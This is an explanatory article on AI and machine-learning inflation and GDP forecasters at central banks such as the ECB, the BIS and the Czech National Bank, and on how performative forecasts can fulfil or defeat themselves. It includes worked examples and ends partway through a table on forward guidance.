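# AI forecasters in central banking and the problem of self-fulfilling predictions

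## How central banks use forecasts and how a forecast can change its outcome

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money and sets its short-term interest rate, usually to keep inflation low and steady. It bases its decisions on forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment. Economists have long made these forecasts with statistical models and their own judgment. Central banks now also use machine-learning models, and traders use similar tools to anticipate what central banks will do.

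A central bank that raises interest rates because of an inflation forecast changes inflation, whereas people who act on a weather forecast don't change the weather. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026) use this contrast in *Forecasting with Feedback* to explain what sets economic forecasting apart. In *Performative Prediction*, the computer scientists Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the influence of a prediction on its own target "performativity". A performative forecast changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. It is self-fulfilling if it moves the outcome towards itself, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it. It is self-defeating if it moves the outcome away from itself, as when drivers learn that a road will be quiet, switch to it and fill it up.

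### The policy rate, the inflation target and the delay

The central bank's main tool is its policy rate, a very short-term interest rate. In Britain this is Bank Rate, which commercial banks earn on money they leave overnight at the Bank of England. *About a rate of (general) interest* (Burr and Willems, 2024) explains how Bank Rate affects other interest rates. A commercial bank has no reason to lend overnight for less than Bank Rate, so Bank Rate sets a floor for other overnight rates. The rate on a longer loan depends on where lenders expect Bank Rate to go during the loan, which is why the rate on a two-year mortgage can rise months before the Bank of England raises Bank Rate. When borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less. Firms that face weaker demand hire fewer people and raise prices and wages more slowly. A cut in the policy rate has the opposite effects.

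The British government has set the Bank of England a target of 2% annual consumer price inflation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, the US Federal Open Market Committee, made up of the Federal Reserve's governors and five of its twelve regional bank presidents, also aims for 2% but uses a different price index.

Prices respond to all this slowly, because firms do not reprice every day. Burr and Willems cite estimates that before the pandemic only about a fifth of UK prices changed in a given month, and that employers typically reset wages once a year. They estimate that from 1997 to 2019 an unexpected rise of one percentage point in Bank Rate lowered the price level by 0.3%, with the effect peaking after about a year, and output by 1.3%, peaking after about two. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November collects estimates of when the effect on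 inflation peaks, which range from nine months to four years. The Bank's staff find a peak at about 12 months in recent UK data, but they warn that such studies track small, short-lived surprises in interest rates and may understate the delay after a lasting change.

Interest rates take a year or so to affect inflation, so a committee has to set them according to where inflation is heading. In November 2026, for example, UK inflation stood at 3.5%, mostly because a conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. The Bank of England had little evidence that the rise was spreading to wages and other prices, but it projected that inflation would reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. Its committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate to 4%, and the one dissenter wanted a bigger increase. With a lag of 12 months, the decision could do little about a peak some eight months away. The committee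 acted because workers and firms might come to treat high inflation as normal after the peak.

### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast is a single number. In its November 2026 report, for example, the Bank of England projected inflation of 4.0% at the end of 2027 and 2.0% at the end of 2028. A density forecast gives probabilities for a range of outcomes. The Bank draws its density forecasts as fan charts, shaded bands that widen into the future, and expects the outcome to fall inside the fan 90% of the time. It bases the width of the fan on the size of its forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic.

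Official statistics arrive late, so forecasters also need a nowcast, an estimate of the current or just-ended quarter made before the official figure is out. In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, Coroneo (2025) calls this step crucial because every projection starts from it. An error in the nowcast carries over into the forecast for next year.

For performative forecasts, the distinction that matters most is between conditional and unconditional ones. A conditional forecast assumes a given path of interest rates, which may not be the path followed. An unconditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen, including the policy response. The forecaster has to assume something about interest rates in either case, and Coroneo describes three choices:

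- Hold the policy rate constant. This is simple, but least believable in a crisis, just when the forecast matters most.
- Use the path that traders expect, as the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England do. Traders are often wrong: in 2010 and 2011 they expected increases in Bank Rate that never came.
- Let the path respond to the forecast economy, as the central banks of Canada, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand do. This yields an unconditional forecast, though outsiders may read the path as a promise.

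Since 2012, the Federal Reserve has published the dot plot, a chart of individual policymakers' anonymous projections of the policy rate.

Readers easily mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one. The Bank of England's November projection put inflation at 1.8% at the end of 2029, slightly under the target, if Bank Rate followed the path traders expected and rose from 4% to 4.9% by the end of 2027. The committee had not promised to follow that path, and its staff's illustrative policy rules pointed to somewhat lower rates in the later years.

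The distinction between conditional and unconditional forecasts can also blur inside a central bank. Federal Reserve staff start from an assumed path for interest rates, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu point out that the staff choose this path with some care and then adjust the results by judgment. If those adjustments include a guess at how the committee will react, the forecast is already partly unconditional, and outsiders cannot tell to what extent.

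### Three routes from forecast to outcome

A forecast can change its outcome most directly by changing what policymakers do. A central bank changes policy in response to forecasts and data according to a rule, stated or inferred, that economists call its reaction function. In normal times, the bank generally raises its rate when inflation looks set to exceed the target and lowers it when inflation looks set to fall short. A committee that receives an above-target forecast of 4% inflation will try to make that forecast wrong, so forecasts that influence policy in this way are self-defeating by design.

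Firms and households can also make an inflation forecast come true by acting on it. A firm that will not change its prices for six months sets them to allow for the inflation it expects over that period, and workers who bargain once a year ask for a pay rise that covers the inflation they expect that year. If they expect 4%, firms charge more and workers demand more, and inflation goes up. Burr and Willems warn that when a central bank does not respond predictably to inflation, the economy becomes prone to inflation that is high because people expect it to be high. The same mechanism can help a central bank if people believe its forecast that inflation will return to 2%.

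It is harder to establish how strongly people react to a published forecast, as opposed to other news. The Bank of England reports that firms in a regular survey quickly lower their own expected price increases after an unexpected rise in interest rates. This is good evidence that firms follow monetary policy, but only indirect evidence that they follow the Bank's forecasts. Firms' attention also varies. The share of surveyed firms that changed prices every month rose from 22% in 2019 to 36% in 2022, when inflation was high and expectations could affect prices much faster.

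Traders are the quickest to act. The price of a bond or currency depends on what buyers expect, so a forecast that changes their expectations changes the price at once. Between December 2021 and June 2022, Bank Rate rose by just under one percentage point, while the British government's longer-term borrowing costs rose by nearly 1.7 points. Burr and Willems attribute part of the difference to traders who knew how the Bank had responded to inflation in the past and expected it to keep tightening. A published forecast of high inflation can have the same effect. Traders infer that the central bank will raise its rate, so market interest rates rise, mortgages cost more, and inflation slows somewhat before the committee has voted. The traders' reaction makes the inflation forecast self-defeating. A forecast of an asset's price can instead be self-fulfilling, because a currency falls if enough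 of its holders believe it will fall and sell it.

Only some of these routes require the forecast to be published. Firms and households can respond only to a forecast that reaches them, through the central bank's reports or the press, but policymakers can respond to an unpublished one. The Federal Reserve's staff prepare a forecast, now called the Tealbook and formerly the Greenbook, before each meeting of the rate-setting committee, and the public sees it only after five years, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets* page. In 2015 the Federal Reserve put one set of these projections on its website by mistake, and Dow Jones Newswires' *Fed Forecasts Leaked 5 Years Early* reports that it took more than three weeks for anyone at the central bank to notice. Economists in the 1950s distinguished public predictions, which can alter events, from private ones,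 which cannot. A secret staff forecast fits neither category, because very few people read it, but they set the interest rate, so it can still alter events.

Traders fall in between. They cannot react to a central bank forecast they have not seen, but they can roughly infer from the rate decision what the committee saw. They also have their own forecasts, and a large fund that trades on an unpublished forecast moves prices with its orders.

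The ECB publishes staff projections four times a year, but its *About the macroeconomic projections* page states that the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, does not endorse them. People who react to the projections are therefore responding to an input to the Council's rate decision.

### Two worked examples

Some simple arithmetic shows why the accuracy of a performative forecast is a poor guide to its quality. Take the self-fulfilling case first. Suppose that inflation would be 2% if nobody saw a forecast. The central bank forecasts 4%, firms and workers half believe it, and prices move half-way from where they would have been to the forecast:

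inflation = 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 3%

Without the forecast of 4%, inflation would have been 2%, so the forecast was two points too high. But the forecast raised inflation to 3%, and an evaluator, who can't observe the 2%, records an error of only one point. If people had believed the forecast more and inflation had moved nine-tenths of the way to 4%, it would have reached 3.8% and the recorded error would have been only 0.2 points. A bad forecast therefore looks more accurate the more harm it does. If people believed it completely, inflation would match it, whatever the number.

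For the self-defeating case, suppose that inflation would be 4% if the central bank did nothing. The target is 2%, and the bank offsets 0.8 of the gap between the forecast and the target. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu use a rule of this form, in which the outcome is the state of the economy plus the policymaker's action, and the action is some multiple of the target minus the forecast. (They add a random error, and the delay of a year or more shrinks to a single step.) The staff forecast 4%:

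inflation = 4 + 0.8 × (2 − 4) = 2.4%

The recorded error is 1.6 points, larger than in the self-fulfilling case, even though the staff predicted exactly where inflation was heading and the bank used their forecast to bring inflation close to the target.

Could the staff have avoided the error by allowing for the bank's response? They would need a self-consistent forecast, one that comes true once everyone has reacted to it. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and economists showed in the 1950s that one exists under fairly general conditions. Here the forecast *f* has to equal the inflation that it produces:

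*f* = 4 + 0.8 × (2 − *f*), so *f* = (4 + 0.8 × 2) / 1.8 = 3.11%

If the staff report 3.11%, the bank responds to a gap of 1.11 points instead of 2, and inflation comes out at 3.11%. The forecast error is zero, but inflation is 0.7 points further from the target than it was after the inaccurate forecast of 4%. A forecast of 4.5% would have brought inflation to exactly 2%, but it would have been off by 2.5 points. In this example, the staff can bring inflation closer to the target only by making a less accurate forecast.

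The conflict arises because the bank takes the forecast at face value, which Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu themselves describe as somewhat naive. If the committee instead knows that the staff have already allowed for its response, it can work back from their figure to the underlying 4% and offset 0.8 of the true gap. Inflation will then be 2.4%, and the staff can correctly forecast it. The extra 0.7 points of inflation therefore arise because the committee reads an unconditional forecast as a conditional one. The remedy requires the staff to know how strongly the committee will react, which in practice they know only roughly.

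### Four views of AI forecasts

There are four main views on AI forecasters in central banking. The first and most optimistic is that AI models predict inflation and growth better than older methods do, and that better predictions help policymakers make better decisions. The second is that central banks should publish their forecasts as a policy tool, because forecasts influence what people expect. Coroneo cites research in which published interest-rate projections reduced traders' uncertainty about American policy. The third is that central banks should publish fewer forecasts. Supporters of this view can point to June 2026, when the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, withheld his own projection from the dot plot, leaving 18 dots for 19 policymakers, and launched a review of the bank's communications (Saphir, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*,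 2026). The fourth is that traders who rely on the same or very similar models will buy and sell together, making prices less stable.

Evidence or proof could help resolve much of the disagreement between these views. Open questions include whether a forecast can be accurate about an outcome that it changes, and what its errors show once policymakers have responded to it. It is also unclear whether an AI model's scores on past data predict how well it will perform in use, and how to measure a forecast's influence or decide who is responsible for it.

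## The case that AI gives central banks better forecasts

The most optimistic of the four views comes largely from the economists who build AI forecasting models, many of whom work at central banks. They point out that conventional inflation models typically use only a handful of indicators and may rest on restrictive assumptions, for example that an extra point of wage growth always adds the same amount to inflation. After the pandemic, the many indicators that ECB staff monitor often pointed in different directions. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) write in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* that traditional models struggled with these conflicting signals, while a machine-learning model helped the staff interpret them. They expect such models to be used more in forecasting and in preparing interest-rate decisions.

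The argument has a second step, which is that better forecasts lead to better decisions. In the earlier example of a self-defeating forecast, a central bank with a 2% target responded to a correct forecast of 4% and brought inflation down to 2.4%. If the staff had wrongly forecast 3%, the same rule would have led the bank to do less:

inflation = 4 + 0.8 × (2 − 3) = 3.2%

The one-point mistake would have left inflation 0.8 points higher. A model that detects inflationary pressure sooner could therefore be very useful to a central bank.

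### How the ECB's forest works

The ECB's model is a quantile regression forest, a method that the statistician Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2006. It forecasts inflation by finding past quarters that resemble the present one and collecting the inflation rates that followed them. The computer proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a random sample of past quarters, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some quarters appear several times and others not at all.
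2. It sorts the sample with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the indicators. One question might be whether wages grew by more than 3%. At each step the computer tries a random selection of indicators and keeps the question that best separates quarters with high inflation afterwards from quarters with low inflation afterwards. It stops when the groups are small. These final groups are the tree's leaves.
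3. It grows many more trees, typically hundreds, each from a new sample. The trees differ, so their individual mistakes tend to average out.
4. It runs the present quarter's indicators through every tree, and the present quarter lands in one leaf of each. Past quarters that often share a leaf with it get large weights.
5. It lists the inflation rates that followed the past quarters, together with the weights. This list is the density forecast.

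The weight has an exact definition. If the forest has *B* trees, and *n* is the number of past quarters in the leaf where the present quarter lands, then

weight of a past quarter = (1/*B*) × (sum of 1/*n* over all trees in which it shares that leaf)

The weights of all past quarters add up to one. The probability that inflation will be at most 3%, for example, is the total weight of the quarters that were followed by inflation of 3% or less. The 84th percentile is the lowest inflation rate for which this probability reaches 84%.

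If a random forest has only five trees, and the present quarter always lands in a leaf with two past quarters, each appearance of a past quarter in such a leaf adds 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.1 to its weight in the forecast.

| Inflation that followed the past quarter | Leaves shared with the present quarter | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.5% | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3.0% | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
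| 4.0% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The median forecast is 2.5%, the mean is 2.9%, and the 16th to 84th percentile range is 2.5% to 4.0%. If the staff had projected 2.3%, their projection would lie below the whole range. ECB economists would then say it carries an upside risk, meaning inflation could well turn out higher than projected.

Each question in a tree applies only to the quarters that earlier questions have grouped together, so the forest can represent effects that depend on other conditions. For example, wage growth might push up inflation only when firms also expect to raise their prices. An economist using a linear model would have to think of that combination and add it by hand.

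The forest also cannot forecast an inflation rate outside the range in its training data, because every percentile is a rate that followed some past quarter. In the example, no indicators, however alarming, could produce a forecast above 4%. A forest trained only on years of low inflation can put most of its weight on the highest rates in those years, but it cannot forecast a surge beyond them. Retraining it after a surge raises the limit, but too late to forecast that surge. A forecaster could instead train the forest on changes in inflation, but the limit would then apply to the size of the change.

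### The forest's record

The ECB has used the forest since the end of 2022 to help produce its short-term inflation forecast and to assess the risks around its main projection. According to Arce and colleagues, the model draws on 60 variables covering inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions. Staff can also trace which variables moved a forecast. In 2025, wages and firms' expectations of their own selling prices were the main reasons for revisions to the projections for core inflation, which leaves out energy and food. The ECB has recently added a forest of the same kind to its tools for nowcasting GDP.

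Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, discussed the forest's risk analysis in a speech in February 2024, and the *Financial Times* wrote about the risks identified in that analysis. Traders could therefore react to the forest's forecasts too.

Arce and colleagues compare the forest with the official projections for core inflation in each quarter of 2025. The Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area) makes these projections once a quarter, while the staff update the forest several times. For the first quarter of 2025, they ran it on 17 October and 29 November 2024 and again on 28 January 2025. For the second and fourth quarters, the forest's range, from the 16th to the 84th percentile, lay mostly or entirely above the official projection. In both quarters, core inflation came in 0.2 percentage points above the projection. The projection was more accurate when it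 was near the middle of the forest's range.

This is a good result, but it covers only four quarters. A coin toss for each of the two misses would get both directions right one time in four. The comparison also slightly favours the forest, because its last update for each quarter used newer data than the official projection did. The width of the range is even harder to judge. Inflation should fall inside a correct range of this kind about 68% of the time, and it would take many more quarters to tell 68% from, say, 50%.

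A 2025 study by Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, which Arce and colleagues cite, covers an earlier period, from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the fourth quarter of 2024. It examines how well the forest detected risks to the official projections in real time. Together, the two evaluations cover 13 quarters, including the fall in inflation after its peak. Lenza and Paredes, who helped develop the model, also co-wrote the 2026 comparison.

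The 2025 forecasts looked only a few months ahead. Interest rates work too slowly for the ECB's response to have made the forecasts wrong in that time, so the scores are fairly clean evidence of the forest's skill. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, which interest-rate decisions mainly depend on, although a better starting point should improve those too.

### BISTRO, one model for many forecasts

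The ECB built its forest for particular forecasts, and a central bank that wanted to forecast something else would have to train another one. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which provides banking services and research to central banks, has tried to replace many such models with one. Its economists describe the result, the BIS Time-series Regression Oracle (BISTRO), in *Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). A user can give the model the history of Peruvian inflation, for example, and get a forecast without training it further.

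BISTRO is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and other language models. It predicts the next stretch of a series of numbers, much as a language model predicts the next word of a text. The BIS started from an existing transformer called MOIRAI, whose developers had trained it on 27 billion observations, mostly from energy, transport and climate, with only about 0.1% from economics and finance. When Koyuncu and colleagues tried MOIRAI on economic series, it forecast poorly and made little use of the other series they supplied, such as oil prices when forecasting inflation.

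They therefore fine-tuned MOIRAI by continuing its training on more specialised data, the BIS dataset of 4,925 series from 63 economies. Exchange rates account for 1,699 of these, prices and earnings for 1,130, interest rates and bond yields for 731, and national accounts for 554. They also trained a model on this dataset alone, and its forecasts were worse. Nearly 5,000 economic series were evidently too few, and the fine-tuned model benefited from patterns MOIRAI had already learned from data on electricity demand and traffic.

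The model learns by predicting data that has been hidden from it. The training procedure first converts every series to daily data by repeating the latest published figure until a new one comes out. It then divides the series into 32-day patches, selects up to 14 series at a time, and masks the last 1.5% to 7% of the patches in some of them. The model predicts the masked values from the remaining data, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the true values more probable. A quarterly GDP figure repeats for about 90 days, so the model could score well simply by copying it. To prevent this, the procedure leaves such repeats out of the score.

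Like the forest, BISTRO gives more weight to the parts of the past that are most relevant to the present forecast. It does this through a mechanism called attention. From each patch, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To find how relevant patch *j* is to the patch it is working on, it multiplies the query *q* of the current patch by the key *k* of patch *j*, number by number, and adds up the results. It then converts these scores into weights that sum to one:

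weight of patch *j* = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ) / (sum of exp(*q* · *k*) over all patches)

BISTRO uses a version of this formula that also accounts for the time between two patches and whether they belong to the same series. The network sums the values using these weights and passes the result through further layers of the same kind. Although the parameters stay fixed after training, the network recalculates the attention weights for each new input. If oil prices start to matter more for inflation, the weights can shift towards them without retraining. BISTRO's forecasts also lack the ceiling that limits the forest's, because the network calculates new numbers instead of choosing among past outcomes.

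Koyuncu and colleagues think BISTRO mainly benefits central banks with little machine-learning expertise or computing power, because they can run it as it is. They call its output a strong first estimate and recommend further fine-tuning or a purpose-built model where it falls short.

### BISTRO's forecast errors

To test the model, Koyuncu and colleagues set aside 1995, 2005, 2015 and the period from 2023 onwards, and trained it on the other years between 1984 and 2024. The model never trained on the outcomes it had to forecast, but when it forecast 1995, it had already trained on data from later years. This is a form of look-ahead bias that did not affect the simplest method it was compared with.

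That competitor is an AR(1) model, a simple rule that forecasters have long found hard to beat. It assumes that the gap between a series and its average shrinks by a fixed proportion each month. If average inflation is 2%, current inflation is 5%, and the gap shrinks by a tenth each month, the model forecasts inflation of 4.7% next month and 2.85% in a year.

The table gives average results across economies. Each number is the model's root mean square error, a measure of typical error that counts large misses more heavily, divided by that of the AR(1) model. A number below one means the model beat the AR(1).

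| Forecast horizon | Inflation: BISTRO | Inflation: MOIRAI | Unemployment: BISTRO | Unemployment: MOIRAI | GDP growth: BISTRO | GDP growth: MOIRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 | – | – |
| 3 months | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.33 |
| 6 months | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| 9 months | – | – | – | – | 0.81 | 1.26 |
| 12 months | 1.03 | 1.69 | 1.23 | 1.57 | 1.44 | 2.12 |

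BISTRO did best on unemployment and GDP growth up to nine months ahead, with errors 15% to 28% smaller than the AR(1) model's. It beat the AR(1) on next-quarter GDP growth in 38 of 49 economies. Fine-tuning clearly helped, because MOIRAI did worse than the AR(1) on GDP at every horizon. Some of the advantage on GDP might disappear in real use, because statistical offices often revise GDP data and the test ignored revisions.

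For inflation, which central banks care about most, the results are weaker. BISTRO beat the AR(1) one month ahead in only 10 of 59 economies. At three and six months it was slightly better on average. At twelve months, a few very bad results distort the average. The ratio of BISTRO's error to the AR(1) model's was 3.87 for Sweden and 2.64 for Italy, but BISTRO beat the AR(1) in 32 of the 59 economies. The median ratio was 0.94 based on the individual country results, though the paper's text gives 0.85. In the United States, BISTRO's error at twelve months was less than half the AR(1) model's. But in emerging economies, MOIRAI forecast inflation better than BISTRO at every horizon.

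Koyuncu and colleagues also ran a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the difference between two models' errors is larger than chance would explain. Statistically significant improvements were fairly rare and occurred at short and medium horizons.

These results support the claim that BISTRO is a useful general tool for forecasting the next two or three quarters, which is narrower than what the optimists claim. A year ahead, when a change in interest rates has much of its effect, BISTRO's average errors were larger than the AR(1) model's for all three variables. The test also did not compare BISTRO with the staff forecasts a central bank would otherwise use.

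### The inflation surge of 2021 and scenarios for interest rates

Averages may understate the value of a model that does well when accuracy matters most. *BISTRO* (2026), a shorter account in the BIS's quarterly review, highlights the model's forecasts of American inflation in 2021, a year when most forecasters got inflation wrong. In March 2021, BISTRO, MOIRAI and the AR(1) model all projected that inflation would settle near 2%. By June, inflation had started to rise. The AR(1) model forecast a steady return to the average and MOIRAI a faster one, while BISTRO forecast that inflation would persist. In September, inflation seemed to have levelled off, and BISTRO projected a slower decline than the other two. In December, it projected high and rising inflation, close to what happened.

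Unlike the four test periods, however, 2021 was in BISTRO's training data. *BISTRO* (2026) points out that this data did not label the series as inflation and gave monthly rather than annual changes. A model that had memorised the series would have forecast the surge perfectly, and BISTRO's March forecast was not perfect. Koyuncu and colleagues repeated the exercise with monthly changes and again found clear differences between the forecasts and the outcome. This is good evidence against exact memorisation. But without memorising any numbers, a model could still learn from the 2021 data that such a rise tends to continue, an advantage the AR(1) model did not have. The test shows that BISTRO can represent a persistent surge, but not that it would have forecast this one at the time.

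BISTRO can also make conditional forecasts, in which the user fixes the future path of one series and the model forecasts another. In one exercise, the BIS team set oil prices 3% lower, 3% higher and 9% higher than they actually were. The 3% rise affected forecast inflation more than the 3% fall, and the 9% rise had more than three times the effect of the 3% rise. Most conventional models would miss this kind of asymmetry.

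The same procedure fails for the policy rate, which the central bank controls. If a user assumes a higher path for the rate, BISTRO forecasts higher inflation. In the past, central banks raised rates when inflation was high, and the model reproduces this correlation but can't infer that higher rates reduce inflation. *BISTRO* acknowledges that a committee can't use the model to predict the effect of raising its rate by half a point.

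The developers made better use of the correlation by giving BISTRO the actual path of American inflation and having it forecast the policy rate, which amounts to estimating the Federal Reserve's reaction function. With data only from 2011 to 2022, when interest rates were mostly near zero, BISTRO projected that rates would stay there despite high inflation. With data going back to 1986, it projected a sharp increase, at first slightly faster than the actual one. The estimated reaction function therefore depends heavily on which years the user includes.

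Both BISTRO and the ECB's forest train on inflation as it turned out after central banks had reacted. Their ordinary forecasts are therefore unconditional ones that assume central banks will behave much as they did before. In the example at the start of this section, a model with a long record of such episodes would learn to forecast 2.4%, the outcome after the bank's response, and not the 4% to which the bank has to respond. If the committee took the 2.4% at face value and reacted only to that, inflation would be

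4 + 0.8 × (2 − 2.4) = 3.7%

The forecast would have been right in every past episode but would still lead to a worse decision. This problem hardly affects forecasts for the next quarter, but it could be serious for forecasts a year or two ahead.

### Nowcasts at the Czech National Bank

The optimists' case is safest for nowcasts, because policy can no longer do much to change the quarter in question. The Czech National Bank has run one of the few comparisons between AI and economists in live use. Its governor, Aleš Michl, presented the results in a lecture at Kyoto University (Czech National Bank, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*). EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports the details.

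The machine is a random forest of 1,000 trees. It works like the ECB's model, except that it averages the trees' predictions into a single number instead of producing a range. Its data include weekly figures on electricity consumption and truck traffic, which come out well before official GDP. Since 2023, the forest has forecast quarterly GDP without human intervention. The bank's economists have made their own forecasts on the same day from the same data, using their judgment and all the bank's models. The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points and the forest's was 0.22.

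The difference of 0.01 points is too small to mean anything. GDP comes out once a quarter, so a comparison that started in 2023 can include about 15 quarters at most. And if "all the bank's models" includes the forest, the economists could see the forest's forecast before they made theirs, which would bring the two sets of errors closer together. Even so, the result supports the optimists' case. The forest was about as accurate as a whole set of models and a team of experts, and its forecasts were made in real time, where look-ahead bias cannot arise. Michl said that the forest would soon be better than the economists.

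The bank has also used AI to forecast inflation. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantile regression forest like the ECB's, with predictors suited to a small economy that trades heavily with its neighbours. A forest produces a distribution, and forecasters usually take its mean or median as their forecast. Blaha and colleagues instead combine different parts of the distribution with weights that change over time, which gave more accurate forecasts than the mean, the median or conventional linear models. They forecast the components of inflation separately and use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each forecast into the contributions of individual indicators. A policymaker can then see whether, for example, import prices or wages are behind a high forecast. Michl co-wrote the paper, and it is unusual for a governor to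 help build a model that informs his decisions.

Central banks have also experimented with language models. In the Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, OpenAI's o1 slightly outperformed the bank's core model, but the test used past inflation data that may have been in o1's training data.

### Who uses these models, and for what

Surveys find wide interest in AI among central banks. The BIS's Irving Fisher Committee, a network of central bank statisticians, surveyed its members in 60 jurisdictions in late 2024 (Naudon, 2025, *IFC survey on central banks’ use of AI and ML*). According to the BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*, a third of the central banks were discussing AI for internal use extensively, 62% moderately and 5% not at all. These figures measure discussion rather than use, and they are about two years old in a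 fast-changing field.

Forecasting is the most common use of AI among central banks in Asia and the Pacific. SEACEN, a research and training centre for the region's central banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026). It found that 95% had applications in economic analysis and forecasting, compared with 79% in customer and corporate services. The 95% presumably includes some plans and trials, because 11% of the banks reported no current use of AI.

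A survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, suggests much less use. More than 60% of responding central banks said AI did not yet support their core operations, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*. Most of those that used AI used it for basic work such as summarising data. The two surveys are compatible because the think tank asked largely about how central banks invest their foreign reserves. A bank can forecast inflation with machine learning while its investment staff do without it.

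In all these cases, AI informs decisions that people make. The ECB's forest contributes to the staff's forecasts and risk assessments, which the Governing Council considers along with many other things. At the Czech National Bank, AI also helps to write the code for machine-learning models and retrain them, but "the judge remains human", according to the lecture as quoted by EconoTimes. NDTV's *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar* quotes a respondent to the think tank's survey who made the same point: "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people."

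An AI forecast can affect the inflation it predicts even when humans make the policy decision, because it can influence how they vote. The size of the effect depends on how much they rely on the model, and a good forecasting record gives them reason to rely on it more.

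## The case for publishing forecasts to steer expectations

The economists who build AI forecasting models mostly think of a forecast as information for the committee that sets interest rates. Supporters of publication care just as much about how a forecast affects everyone else, which is why they want it published. If firms and workers expect 2% inflation and set prices and wages accordingly, the central bank can reach 2% with smaller changes in interest rates.

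Woodford (2005), in *Central-Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness*, argues that central banks affect the economy as much through expectations as through their direct dealings in the overnight money market. In the earlier example of a self-fulfilling forecast, people's reaction pushed inflation up, but it can also bring inflation down. Suppose that inflation would be 4% without a forecast, the bank publishes a forecast of 2%, and prices again move half-way towards it:

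inflation = 4 + 0.5 × (2 − 4) = 3%

The bank now has to raise interest rates only enough to lower inflation by one point instead of two. If it does, its forecast of 2% comes true. If nobody believes the forecast, the bank gains nothing by publishing it.

Woodford argues that explaining what a central bank is doing helps if people can't work it out by watching the bank, and does no harm otherwise. He cites a model by Orphanides and Williams in which people forecast inflation by fitting a regression to recent data. They mistake a temporary rise in inflation for a change in the bank's goal, which makes inflation harder to control. Once the bank credibly announces a long-run target, people no longer have to estimate it, and the bank can keep both inflation and output steadier.

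### Why expected interest rates matter more than today's

Woodford applies the same reasoning to the policy rate. If everyone knew that a rise of a full percentage point would last only one night, hardly anyone would change their spending. A rise affects spending because it changes what people expect the rate to be over the following months and years.

Without any extra charge for risk, the interest rate on a two-year loan is the average policy rate that lenders expect over the 24 months. If the central bank raises the policy rate from 3% to 4% and lenders expect the rise to last one month, the loan's rate is (4 + 23 × 3) / 24 = 3.04%. If the bank instead leaves the policy rate at 3% but convinces lenders that it will be 4% from the seventh month on, the loan's rate is (6 × 3 + 18 × 4) / 24 = 3.75%. In this example, an announcement that lenders believe raises the loan's rate much more than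 a brief actual increase does.

Market data fit this account. Woodford cites Refet Gürkaynak's finding that bond and share prices hardly moved when the Federal Reserve changed its rate a meeting earlier or later than traders expected, but did move when its statement changed traders' view of the later path of rates. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) estimates that, from 1996 to 2007, two-year and five-year government borrowing costs rose by about 0.02 percentage points when traders raised the policy rate they expected for the next quarter by 0.01 points.

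Some central banks publish a forecast of their own policy rate. New Zealand's central bank began doing so in 1997, Norway's in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. These forecasts are a form of forward guidance, the term for any statement by a central bank about the likely future path of its policy rate. Svensson (2015), in *Forward guidance*, treats published rate forecasts as an ordinary part of monetary policy rather than an emergency measure.

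A bank that wants to avoid such statements can assume a constant rate in its forecasts, but Woodford shows that this can lead to contradictions. In February 2004, the Bank of England projected that if its rate stayed at 4%, inflation would reach the 2% target in early 2006 and about 2.4% a year later. But the Bank aimed for 2% inflation two years ahead. If events went as projected, its two-year forecast in February 2005 would be 2.4%, and it would have to raise its rate. The projection therefore implied that the Bank would not hold its rate at 4%, contradicting its own assumption.

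### Predictions and promises

When a central bank announces that its rate will probably stay low until a certain date, it may be predicting its own behaviour or making a promise. Campbell and colleagues call a prediction Delphic guidance, after the Greek oracle, and a promise Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Delphic guidance helps by reducing uncertainty. In their example, the Federal Reserve said in January 2012 that it expected to keep rates exceptionally low until "late 2014", and readers could not tell whether it was forecasting a weak economy or promising to keep rates low even if the economy recovered.

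The difference matters most when the policy rate has reached zero and the bank can't cut it much further. Woodford uses a standard model with two equations. With simple numbers in place of its coefficients, they are:

output gap = expected output gap next period − 0.5 × (policy rate − expected inflation next period − natural rate)

inflation = 0.5 × output gap + expected inflation next period

The output gap is the difference between actual output and its normal level. The natural rate is the interest rate, minus inflation, that would keep output at that normal level. Suppose the natural rate is −2% in a recession lasting one period and 2% in the next period, and the economy is back to normal after that. The central bank can raise its rate to 2% as soon as the recession ends, or promise during the recession to raise it only to 1%.

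| | Without the promise | With the promise |
|---|---|---|
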